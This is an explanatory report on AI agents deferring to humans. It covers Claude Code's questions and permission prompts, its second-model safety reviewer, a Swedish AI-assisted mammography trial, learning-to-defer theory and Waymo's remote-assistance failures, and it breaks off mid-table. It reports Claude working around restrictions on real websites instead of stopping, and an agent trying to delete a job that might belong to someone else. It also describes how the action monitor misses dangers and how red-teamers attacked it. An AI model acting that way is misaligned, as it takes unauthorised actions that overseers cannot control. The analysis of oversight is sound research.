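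Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the sessions, so Claude labeled how complex each task was, why it had stopped and why users had stepped in. Anthropic checked labels against internal data where it could. In a related set of labels, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved in an action, but it sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was. With so many sessions, the sampling error is below one percentage point, so any serious error would come from the labels. The sessions also come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software, where a test can quickly show whether the work is right.

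### Questions and interruptions

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic.

The study uses "more than twice as often" for two different comparisons. In the main text, Anthropic compares how often Claude asked on the most complex tasks with how often it asked on the simplest. In the summary, which the investment association CFA UK reproduces, Anthropic compares Claude with its users on the most complex tasks. Both statements fit the figures. Claude's 16.4% is 2.3 times the users' 7.1%, and the first comparison implies that Claude asked in fewer than about 8% of turns on the simplest tasks.

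The most common reasons were as follows. The lists are incomplete, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
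| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops concerned vague or incomplete requests, the focus of most research on clarification. Claude stopped far more often to ask the user to choose between several ways to proceed.

The interruptions give a rough idea of the questions that Claude should have asked and didn't. In nearly a third of them, users supplied context or a correction. If that share also held on the most complex tasks, users had to do this in about 2.3% of turns on those tasks. That figure counts only the gaps that users noticed while Claude was still working.

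Users also changed how they supervised as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that people stop checking each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The most experienced users are also unusually active. The data includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day.

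Data from other companies' agents built on Claude supports the same conclusion. People were involved in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on the most complex, so whether the agent stops by itself matters more on complex tasks.

### Why asking more often is not the same as asking well

Claude asks questions more often on hard tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic warns, however, that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

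Suppose that 16 of every 100 turns on hard tasks contain a decision that the user's answer would change. One agent asks in exactly those 16 turns. Another asks in 16 turns picked at random and catches only two or three of those decisions. If both ask half as often on easy tasks, a chart of questions against complexity would look identical for the two agents. Part of the rise in questions on harder tasks may also come from users rather than the model. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts, and people may use this mode more for difficult work.

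A better test would record what Claude was about to do before it asked each question, and how often the answer changed that plan. It would also have to record when Claude asked, because Gulati and colleagues showed that a late answer can be worth much less.

The closest published figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but only 3% of requests for permission to carry out a single action. A question about a plan is therefore 13 times as likely to change what Claude does as a permission request. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covered about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

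### What a permission prompt is worth when people nearly always say yes

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, the share was 97%.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

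To see how this affects the value of a prompt, suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each dangerous command that runs destroys ten hours of work.

| Share of dangerous commands the user catches | Average time saved by one prompt |
|---|---|
| 100% | 36 seconds |
| 17%, as early in a session | 6 seconds |
| 5%, as after 50 prompts | 2 seconds |

If reading and answering a prompt takes five seconds, the prompt is barely worth showing early in the session and not worth showing later. The formula for the value of information assumes that the adviser's error rate is fixed. But if prompts tire people, each needless one also makes the next answer less reliable, and a developer who evaluates each prompt separately will show too many.

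The testers were not protecting their own work, and a developer whose database is at risk might read more carefully. But working developers show signs of the same problem. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand, though the survey can't show which causes which.

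Many users turn the questions off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A product that asks too often can therefore end up not asking at all, even about the rare command that warrants a question.

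### Auto mode: a second model answers instead

Anthropic's remedy was to have another model review most of the risky actions. According to Anthropic, auto mode works as follows:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later and undo them.
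3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the second model. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check objects, the model reasons through the case and makes a final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

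The second model receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. It has to judge what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

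The quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. Claude usually tries again after a wrong block, without taking the user's time.

Missed dangers are more serious, and the miss rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic ran its own tests and also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the system. It then strengthened the system and had Apollo test it again. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate stress test in which it was unclear what the user had permitted.

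| Test | Dangerous actions that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the changes | 7% |
| 128 ambiguous requests, reported by Machine Heart | 81% |

The first figure is the most realistic, but it is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, someone who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The 81% figure comes from a test full of such doubtful cases. In addition, many of the risky actions in that test were edits to project files, which step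 2 allows without a check.

Auto mode still did far better than the testers, and adding their decisions to it would barely have helped. It missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so together they would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the raters who improved on the AI were examining sentences, whereas the testers were clicking through prompts to get on with something else.

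Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

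Auto mode also pools supervision. It uses the same instructions for judging actions in every deployment, so an improvement prompted by one of Apollo's attacks protects all users. Each user or company can add its own list of trusted servers and code repositories to account for differences between deployments. The drawback of pooling is that errors are correlated, because every deployment relies on the same check, whereas careless users overlook different things.

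### One person, several agents

Even with fewer permission prompts, many people now have more agents than they can attend to. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, ran at least three agents at the same time at some point each week.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents and, according to Wang and colleagues, to sort the agents' competing requests.

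*The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports from the same study that agents spend about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person. The wait matters little if the person is busy with something more important, but it suggests that Claude often asks questions when no one is there to answer. In that situation, the optimal policies for shared attention favour asking early and carrying on with other work.

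A company can also adjust how readily its agents ask. OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, uses customer-service agents that pass difficult cases to staff, and it can change the thresholds for doing so when few staff are available. Wang and colleagues cite this as an example of basing the decision to ask on how busy people are.

### What developers write down about asking

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the model should behave, also says that Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting for answers on long tasks. For example, Claude can ask a question while it continues with other work, or make choices that people can easily see and reverse. Anthropic says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

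OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models to weigh the problems a wrong assumption could cause against the burden of asking a question. In conversation, they should usually attempt the request and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong guess would cause too much trouble or the request is too unclear.

Both companies in effect describe the value of information in words. OpenAI's default of trying first suits mistakes that the user can easily correct, as with REVOIR, while Anthropic emphasises mistakes that nobody can undo. Neither document specifies how much of a user's time is worth spending to avoid a mistake, so training determines how the model balances the two.

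### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

Sometimes an agent knows exactly what the user wants but has no permitted way to do it. The constitution says that Claude should then report that it can't do the task as specified, and should not get around a safeguard to finish it.

In practice it has not always done so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October and earlier in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and systems, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web or filling in forms. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal,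 but turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

In the February study, Claude gave requesting missing access as the reason for 12% of its stops and getting approval as the reason for 11%, so it often does respect such limits. Nobody has published how often it met a limit and carried on, so the two sets of findings can't be combined into a rate.

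Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about the target, the permitted actions and the limits of network access might have prevented some of the cases. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, and the company also relies on training and automatic checks. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude must look for another way to reach the goal while taking care not to look for a way around the block.

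Better calibration would not necessarily make an agent stop to ask. An agent can be right to be 99% sure that a workaround will finish the task and still not have permission to use it. If the developer counts only whether the task gets done, asking has almost no value, and the agent will go ahead. It has a reason to stop only if exceeding its permission counts as a loss even when the task succeeds.

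## Mammography in Sweden: software that decides how many radiologists read a scan

Anthropic could not cleanly compare auto mode with manual approval, because users chose their own mode. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, avoided this problem by assigning women to groups at random. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at Lund University enrolled about 106,000 women at four sites in south-west Sweden and divided them into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software decided whether a scan needed a second radiologist.

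### One reader or two

Double reading is standard in European screening, although many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. At the report's assumed pace of 50 scans an hour, finding each extra cancer takes about 45 hours of a specialist's time.

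In the trial's standard procedure, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. Either could clear the woman, recall her for more tests, or refer the scan to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. The procedure in the AI group was as follows:

1. A program called Transpara gives the scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans fall at each level.
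2. One radiologist reads a scan that scores 1 to 9. Two read a scan that scores 10.
3. The radiologists see the score from the start. If it is 8 or higher, they first examine the images unaided and then turn on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
4. They recall any woman whose scan is in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding is obviously a false alarm. They decide about everyone else as usual, and can still refer a scan to a meeting.

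The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

Transpara is a product of pooled supervision. Its developer built it using more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, with biopsy results to confirm the cancers. The data included earlier scans on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer.

The interim report shows how unevenly the score distributed the cancers among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

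| Risk score | Radiologists | Share of scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 76% | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 16% | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 7% | 208 | 14 |

The software failed to score the remaining 0.8% of scans, which two radiologists read.

If the extra cancers found by second readers are spread across the scores in the same way as these cancers, a second reading of scans that score 10 would find one more cancer for about every 190 readings, or about four hours of work. Finding one more cancer among all other scans would take about 14,000 readings, or 280 hours. The true difference may be smaller, because the first radiologist may rarely miss cancers with high scores.

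Even with a single reading, radiologists spent roughly 100 hours on scans scored 1 to 7, the bottom of the scale, for each cancer they found there. The trial did not test leaving those scans to the software alone. Lång and colleagues note that doing so would be legally and ethically uncertain, whereas having a radiologist make the final decision meets existing requirements.

### More cancers found with 44% fewer readings

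*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which added interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round.

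| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, even counting those at joint meetings. At 50 scans an hour, that would save about 970 hours, or six months of one person's work, though nobody measured the time directly. The false alarm rate barely changed, and in both groups screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

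The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more in exchange for the lighter workload, so the new procedure narrowly passed.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was significant but needs careful interpretation, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the groups about equally healthy. Some of the gap may be chance, but the rest must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light after the two-year follow-up, or never. Early detection can help a patient whose cancer would have come to light later, but it leads to needless treatment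 if the cancer never would have. Reassuringly, each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method. Errors could then become correlated across regions, because if the software consistently scored one type of cancer too low, scans showing it would lose their second reader in every region using the software. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, may be one such type. It was the only main type that radiologists in the trial found less often in the AI group, at 31 cases against 40. That difference could easily be chance, and an earlier study did not find that these cancers get low scores.

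### What the trial cannot separate

The software removed the second reader from most scans, showed radiologists how risky each scan was, and marked suspicious areas. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes, so it doesn't show what allocating readers would achieve on its own.

The increase in cancers found probably came from the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the top 1%. Most scans in the AI group had fewer readers than they would have had in the other group, and none routinely had more. Removing readers can't directly find more cancers, although a lighter workload might keep radiologists more alert. The scores, marks and recall instruction probably also made up for any cancers the missing second readers would have caught. A hospital that copied only the allocation, and hid the scores and marks from its radiologists, could save the same time but find fewer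 cancers than before.

Separating the effects would take at least two more groups. In one, the software would decide how many radiologists read each scan but would not show them its scores or marks. In the other, radiologists would see the scores and marks, but two would read every scan. Other studies give some indication. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each scan. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. In ScreenTrustCAD, software replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection was 4% higher, enough to rule out a meaningful loss. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the trials tested different questions.

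The Swedish researchers deliberately let the software influence the radiologists. They expected that radiologists who knew a scan was low-risk would raise fewer false alarms, and that those who knew it was high-risk would miss fewer cancers. Seeing an AI's verdict can lead people to repeat its mistakes, as happened with the raters studied by Jain and colleagues. But the radiologists still used their own judgement, recalling only 39% of the 1% of women the software rated highest-risk, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the software too much as they grow used to it.

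All the reading took place at one unit, with one make of scanner and one version of the software. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read a scan alone.

### Deferring only when the adviser is better

The theory behind such systems is older than the software. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a classifier that is allowed to abstain. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, and c the price of abstaining, measured as a fraction of the loss from one error. The classifier should abstain when

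1 − p > c

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as making an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that this rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

Chow's penalty for abstaining is the same for every case, whoever takes over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that somebody still has to decide after the classifier abstains, and may decide badly. They introduced learning to defer, in which the developer trains the system to minimise the errors of the classifier and the adviser together. They proved that learning to defer reduces to abstaining at a fixed penalty when the adviser's expected loss is the same on every case.

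Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when only errors count. If q is the probability that the adviser is right about this particular case, the system should defer when q is at least p. If the adviser's time costs c, it should defer when

q − p > c

Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas without pigment, which are hard for a model to classify but may be even harder for a doctor. To use invented figures, suppose a model must classify two skin lesions as cancerous or not, and we count the doctor's time on each case as equal to 0.05 of an error.

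| Lesion | Model's chance of error | Doctor's chance of error | Expected loss if the model decides | Expected loss if the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pigment | 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| With pigment | 15% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Chow's rule, with a penalty of 0.05 for consulting the doctor, sends both lesions to the doctor, for a total expected loss of 0.53. Learning to defer sends only the pigmented one, for a total of 0.48, although the model is much surer about that one. If the doctor has time for only one case and the model sends the one it is less sure about, the total is 0.60, which is worse than the 0.55 from never consulting the doctor.

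Using the doctor's view as a second opinion would not help in the unpigmented case. If the doctor and the model err independently and disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the doctor's answer gives no reason for changing the model's output and has no value of information.

To learn such a rule, Mozannar and Sontag give the classifier one extra output, which means "defer". They train it on past cases for which they know both the right answer and what the expert decided. The loss on each case is

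−log P(right answer) − log P(defer)

with the second term included only if the expert was right. P is the share of probability that the classifier gives to an output, and all the shares add up to 1. Training therefore pushes "defer" up on the kinds of case that the expert usually gets right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, "defer" ends up above every answer exactly when q is greater than p. Training both decisions together also lets a small model concentrate on the cases that the expert finds hard, instead of spending its limited capacity on those it will hand over anyway.

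The method needs many records of advisers' decisions. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling records from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. But a rule learned that way fits the average adviser, so it might send a case to the one doctor who is bad at cases like it.

By this standard, the Swedish trial allocated second readers by a proxy, a score for how likely a scan was to show cancer. A second reader helps most where the first is likely to be wrong and the second is likely to correct the mistake. An obvious tumour that scores 10 hardly needs a second reader, but a faint one that scores 9 might. The scans that two radiologists read in the standard group could help to train a better rule. But the second radiologist knew what the first had decided, so the records would understate how often independent readers disagree.

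### Advisers with a queue

An adviser who is better on every case may still not have time for all of them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can answer a question itself or queue it for an expert. Deferring one question makes later ones wait, so deferring becomes less worthwhile as the backlog grows.

In their main experiments a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round, and the queue holds at most eight. Their formulas then give the highest accuracy at which the model should still hand over a question:

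| Questions already waiting | Defer only if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

These figures are for the last question of a run. The limits can be even lower earlier in the run, because deferring a question may also delay later ones. If the expert answered immediately, the limit would always be 75%.

The system also has to estimate the model's accuracy, using only the deferred questions that the expert has already reviewed. If the model happens to do well on its first few reviewed answers at some level of confidence, the system may stop deferring at that level and never correct its overestimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the evidence, so the system defers more at the start and less as reviews come in. They proved that the extra loss from having to learn the model's accuracy grows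 only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided that no level's accuracy is too close to a threshold.

The tests used small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions, with confidence measured by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. Agreement predicted accuracy fairly well in mathematics but was nearly useless on the medical questions, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On the medical questions, a system that took agreement at face value lost 20 to 65 times as much through avoidable mistakes as the best version that learned from reviews.

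The Swedish trial used a fixed cut-off instead, so a scan that scored 10 got two readers however long the queue was. A clinic could in principle lower the cut-off to 9 on quiet days. Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert is always right, so they leave out the expert mistakes that learning to defer accounts for. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses that gap with a system that learns which advisers are good at which cases and keeps each one within a long-run workload limit.

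Advisers also get worse as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. The paper's system counts the cases it has already sent to a person and accounts for the expected decline. In one simulated pattern, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, and then falls towards 70%. In the skin lesion example above, the doctor should stop receiving pigmented cases once their accuracy on them drops below 90%, because their advantage over the model's 85% is then too small to justify asking them.

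On four sets of images, this system was more accurate than earlier methods that deferred the same share of cases. The people were simulated and never recovered during a session, so the results do not show how much a real radiologist would gain from a break.

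## Waymo: robotaxis that request advice from a remote centre

A driverless taxi that stops to ask for advice may be blocking a road, so it needs an answer quickly, whereas a scan can wait until the next morning for a radiologist. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, keeps staff on duty around the clock to answer its cars' requests. In the winter of 2025–26 this arrangement failed in two ways. During a power cut in San Francisco, so many cars requested advice at once that the staff could not keep up. Three weeks later in Texas, a car acted on a quick but wrong answer.

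### How a request works

Waymo calls its advisers remote assistance agents. The company explained their work in Waymo's reply to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who was investigating the industry:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question to a remote centre. It may do this even when it is confident enough to carry on.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free adviser who is certified for that type of request.
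3. The car stays in control and keeps working on the question. It usually settles the matter before an answer arrives.
4. If the answer comes first, the car can use it, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.
5. The adviser returns to the pool and takes the next question, which may come from a different car.

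The questions range from whether a car is clean to how it can get round an obstacle. Advisers do not steer the cars. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

Step 3 resembles Wang and colleagues' model, in which an agent keeps searching after asking a person. Waymo says the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers, but it does not say how often an adviser had already started looking at the video.

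### How much help 70 people can give

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 advisers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each week the cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides. A message typically took 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. The whole exchange, including the adviser's thinking time, took seconds on average.

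These figures set a ceiling on how much help the cars can receive:

70 advisers × 168 hours × 60 minutes = 705,600 minutes a week

That is about 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 rides, or roughly 11 seconds per mile. The time advisers actually spend helping cars must be lower, since they are not busy every minute and have other duties. For example, when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, an adviser called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a typical ride takes up a minute of an adviser's time or two seconds. Waymo would need spare staff in either case, because a car that rarely asks for advice may still need a fast reply.

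The fleet has since grown. A federal investigation in November 2026 covered 2,895 cars, nearly three-quarters of the fleet according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), which implies a total of about 4,000. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) cites reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000. At February's ratio of one adviser to 43 cars, a fleet of that size would need about 470 advisers on duty, unless each car requests advice less often.

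### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask an adviser to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

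City supervisors questioned Waymo about this in March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That total may count some cars more than once, since it is half the fleet Waymo reported for six cities two months later. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car. Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The surge in requests also delayed answers on emergency crews' hotline to the company.

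A shared centre normally handles uneven demand well. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each question takes an adviser one minute, so that 50 advisers are busy on average. If the cars ask independently, they need more than 70 advisers at once only about 0.3% of the time, because a busy moment in one city usually coincides with a quiet one in another. If Waymo instead split the fleet into ten groups of 300 cars, each with seven advisers, each group would be short of advisers about 13% of the time.

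This advantage disappears when a single event prompts many cars to ask. If every car asks twice an hour, the fleet needs 100 advisers, so 70 cannot keep up. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 70 questions a minute. The table shows where the queue levels off if advisers answer in order and each car stays still while it waits for its answer. In the last row, 1,000 cars in one city ask after every ten minutes of driving, and the other 2,000 still ask once an hour.

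| Demand | Advisers needed | Time from question to answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every car asks once an hour | 50 | 1 minute | 50 |
| Every car asks twice an hour | 100 | 13 minutes | 900 |
| One city has a power cut | 133 | 13 minutes | 570 in that city, 370 elsewhere |

In the last case, more than half of the cars in the affected city are stuck at any moment, and cars in cities with power wait just as long. Real cars settle many questions themselves, which would shorten the queue, but stalled cars can also block each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that this happened in San Francisco, and that staff might then have to free certain cars before others. An adviser who treats each request separately could easily miss that the order matters.

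Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's account largely supports this. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and said after the event that it was adjusting them to its current scale.

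Hiring enough advisers for the worst day would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. A car could instead request advice less readily as the queue grows, like the system Saketos and colleagues designed for language models. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its advisers are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. Robotics researchers also study how to allocate human helpers among machines.

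Waymo's main remedy was a software update that alerts the whole fleet when an area has lost power, so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. Many of the cars had been asking versions of the same question, and the power cut was most of the answer. Sharing that one fact can replace thousands of separate confirmations, although each car must still judge the traffic at each junction. The update helps only with power cuts, and a flood or an earthquake could produce a different question that no one has prepared for.

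### A wrong answer that the car followed

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the remote centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An adviser in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

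The car was behaving correctly until it received advice. All seven companies that Markey questioned had assured him their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and he cites this case as a reason for doubt. Waymo's description of the safeguard suggests why it may not have worked. The company says its cars refuse path suggestions that are unsafe in the conditions at the time. A car can reject a path with a cyclist in it because it can see the cyclist. But this car asked about the bus's signals because it was unsure of them, so it probably didn't have strong enough evidence to overrule the adviser.

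It could still have considered how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and we assign a loss of 1 to waiting unnecessarily and 1,000 to passing a bus while children are boarding. If the adviser is wrong 2% of the time, a "No" reduces the probability of active signals from 90% to about 16%. Driving on would then have an expected loss of about 155, compared with less than 1 for waiting. The car should stay where it is whatever the adviser says, so the question has no value.

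For a "No" to justify driving on, the adviser's error rate, e, would have to satisfy

0.9 × e × 1,000 < 0.1 × (1 − e) × 1

This means fewer than about one wrong answer in 9,000. If the car required two advisers to say "No", each could be wrong about 1% of the time, provided their errors were independent. The catastrophe theorems assume a mentor who is almost always safe, and every adviser at a remote centre would have to meet that standard on every shift.

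The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey asked whether a slow connection had given the adviser an outdated picture. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the stop arms were still extended when the car passed. The adviser was in the United States, so Waymo's use of staff abroad can't explain the error.

Asking for advice may also affect who is responsible for the driving. Waymo says its software is always the driver. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that supplying a single input can make a person a driver. On that view, a car that asks for help might count as only partly automated for a few tens of seconds, with a human responsible for supervising it.

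Waymo's own software was at fault in other cases. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations by its cars, and schools in Atlanta six. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update that it said it had completed on 17 November. The wrong answer in Austin came almost two months after the update.

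International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether the update had fixed the problem. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

A software update could change when the car asks for advice or what it does with the reply, but it will not prevent advisers from giving wrong answers.

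### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked seven companies how often their cars invoked remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions changed the car's driving plan. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often people intervene. Their letters give these replies:

| Company | Reply |
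|---|---|
| Aurora (driverless trucks) | The frequency varies |
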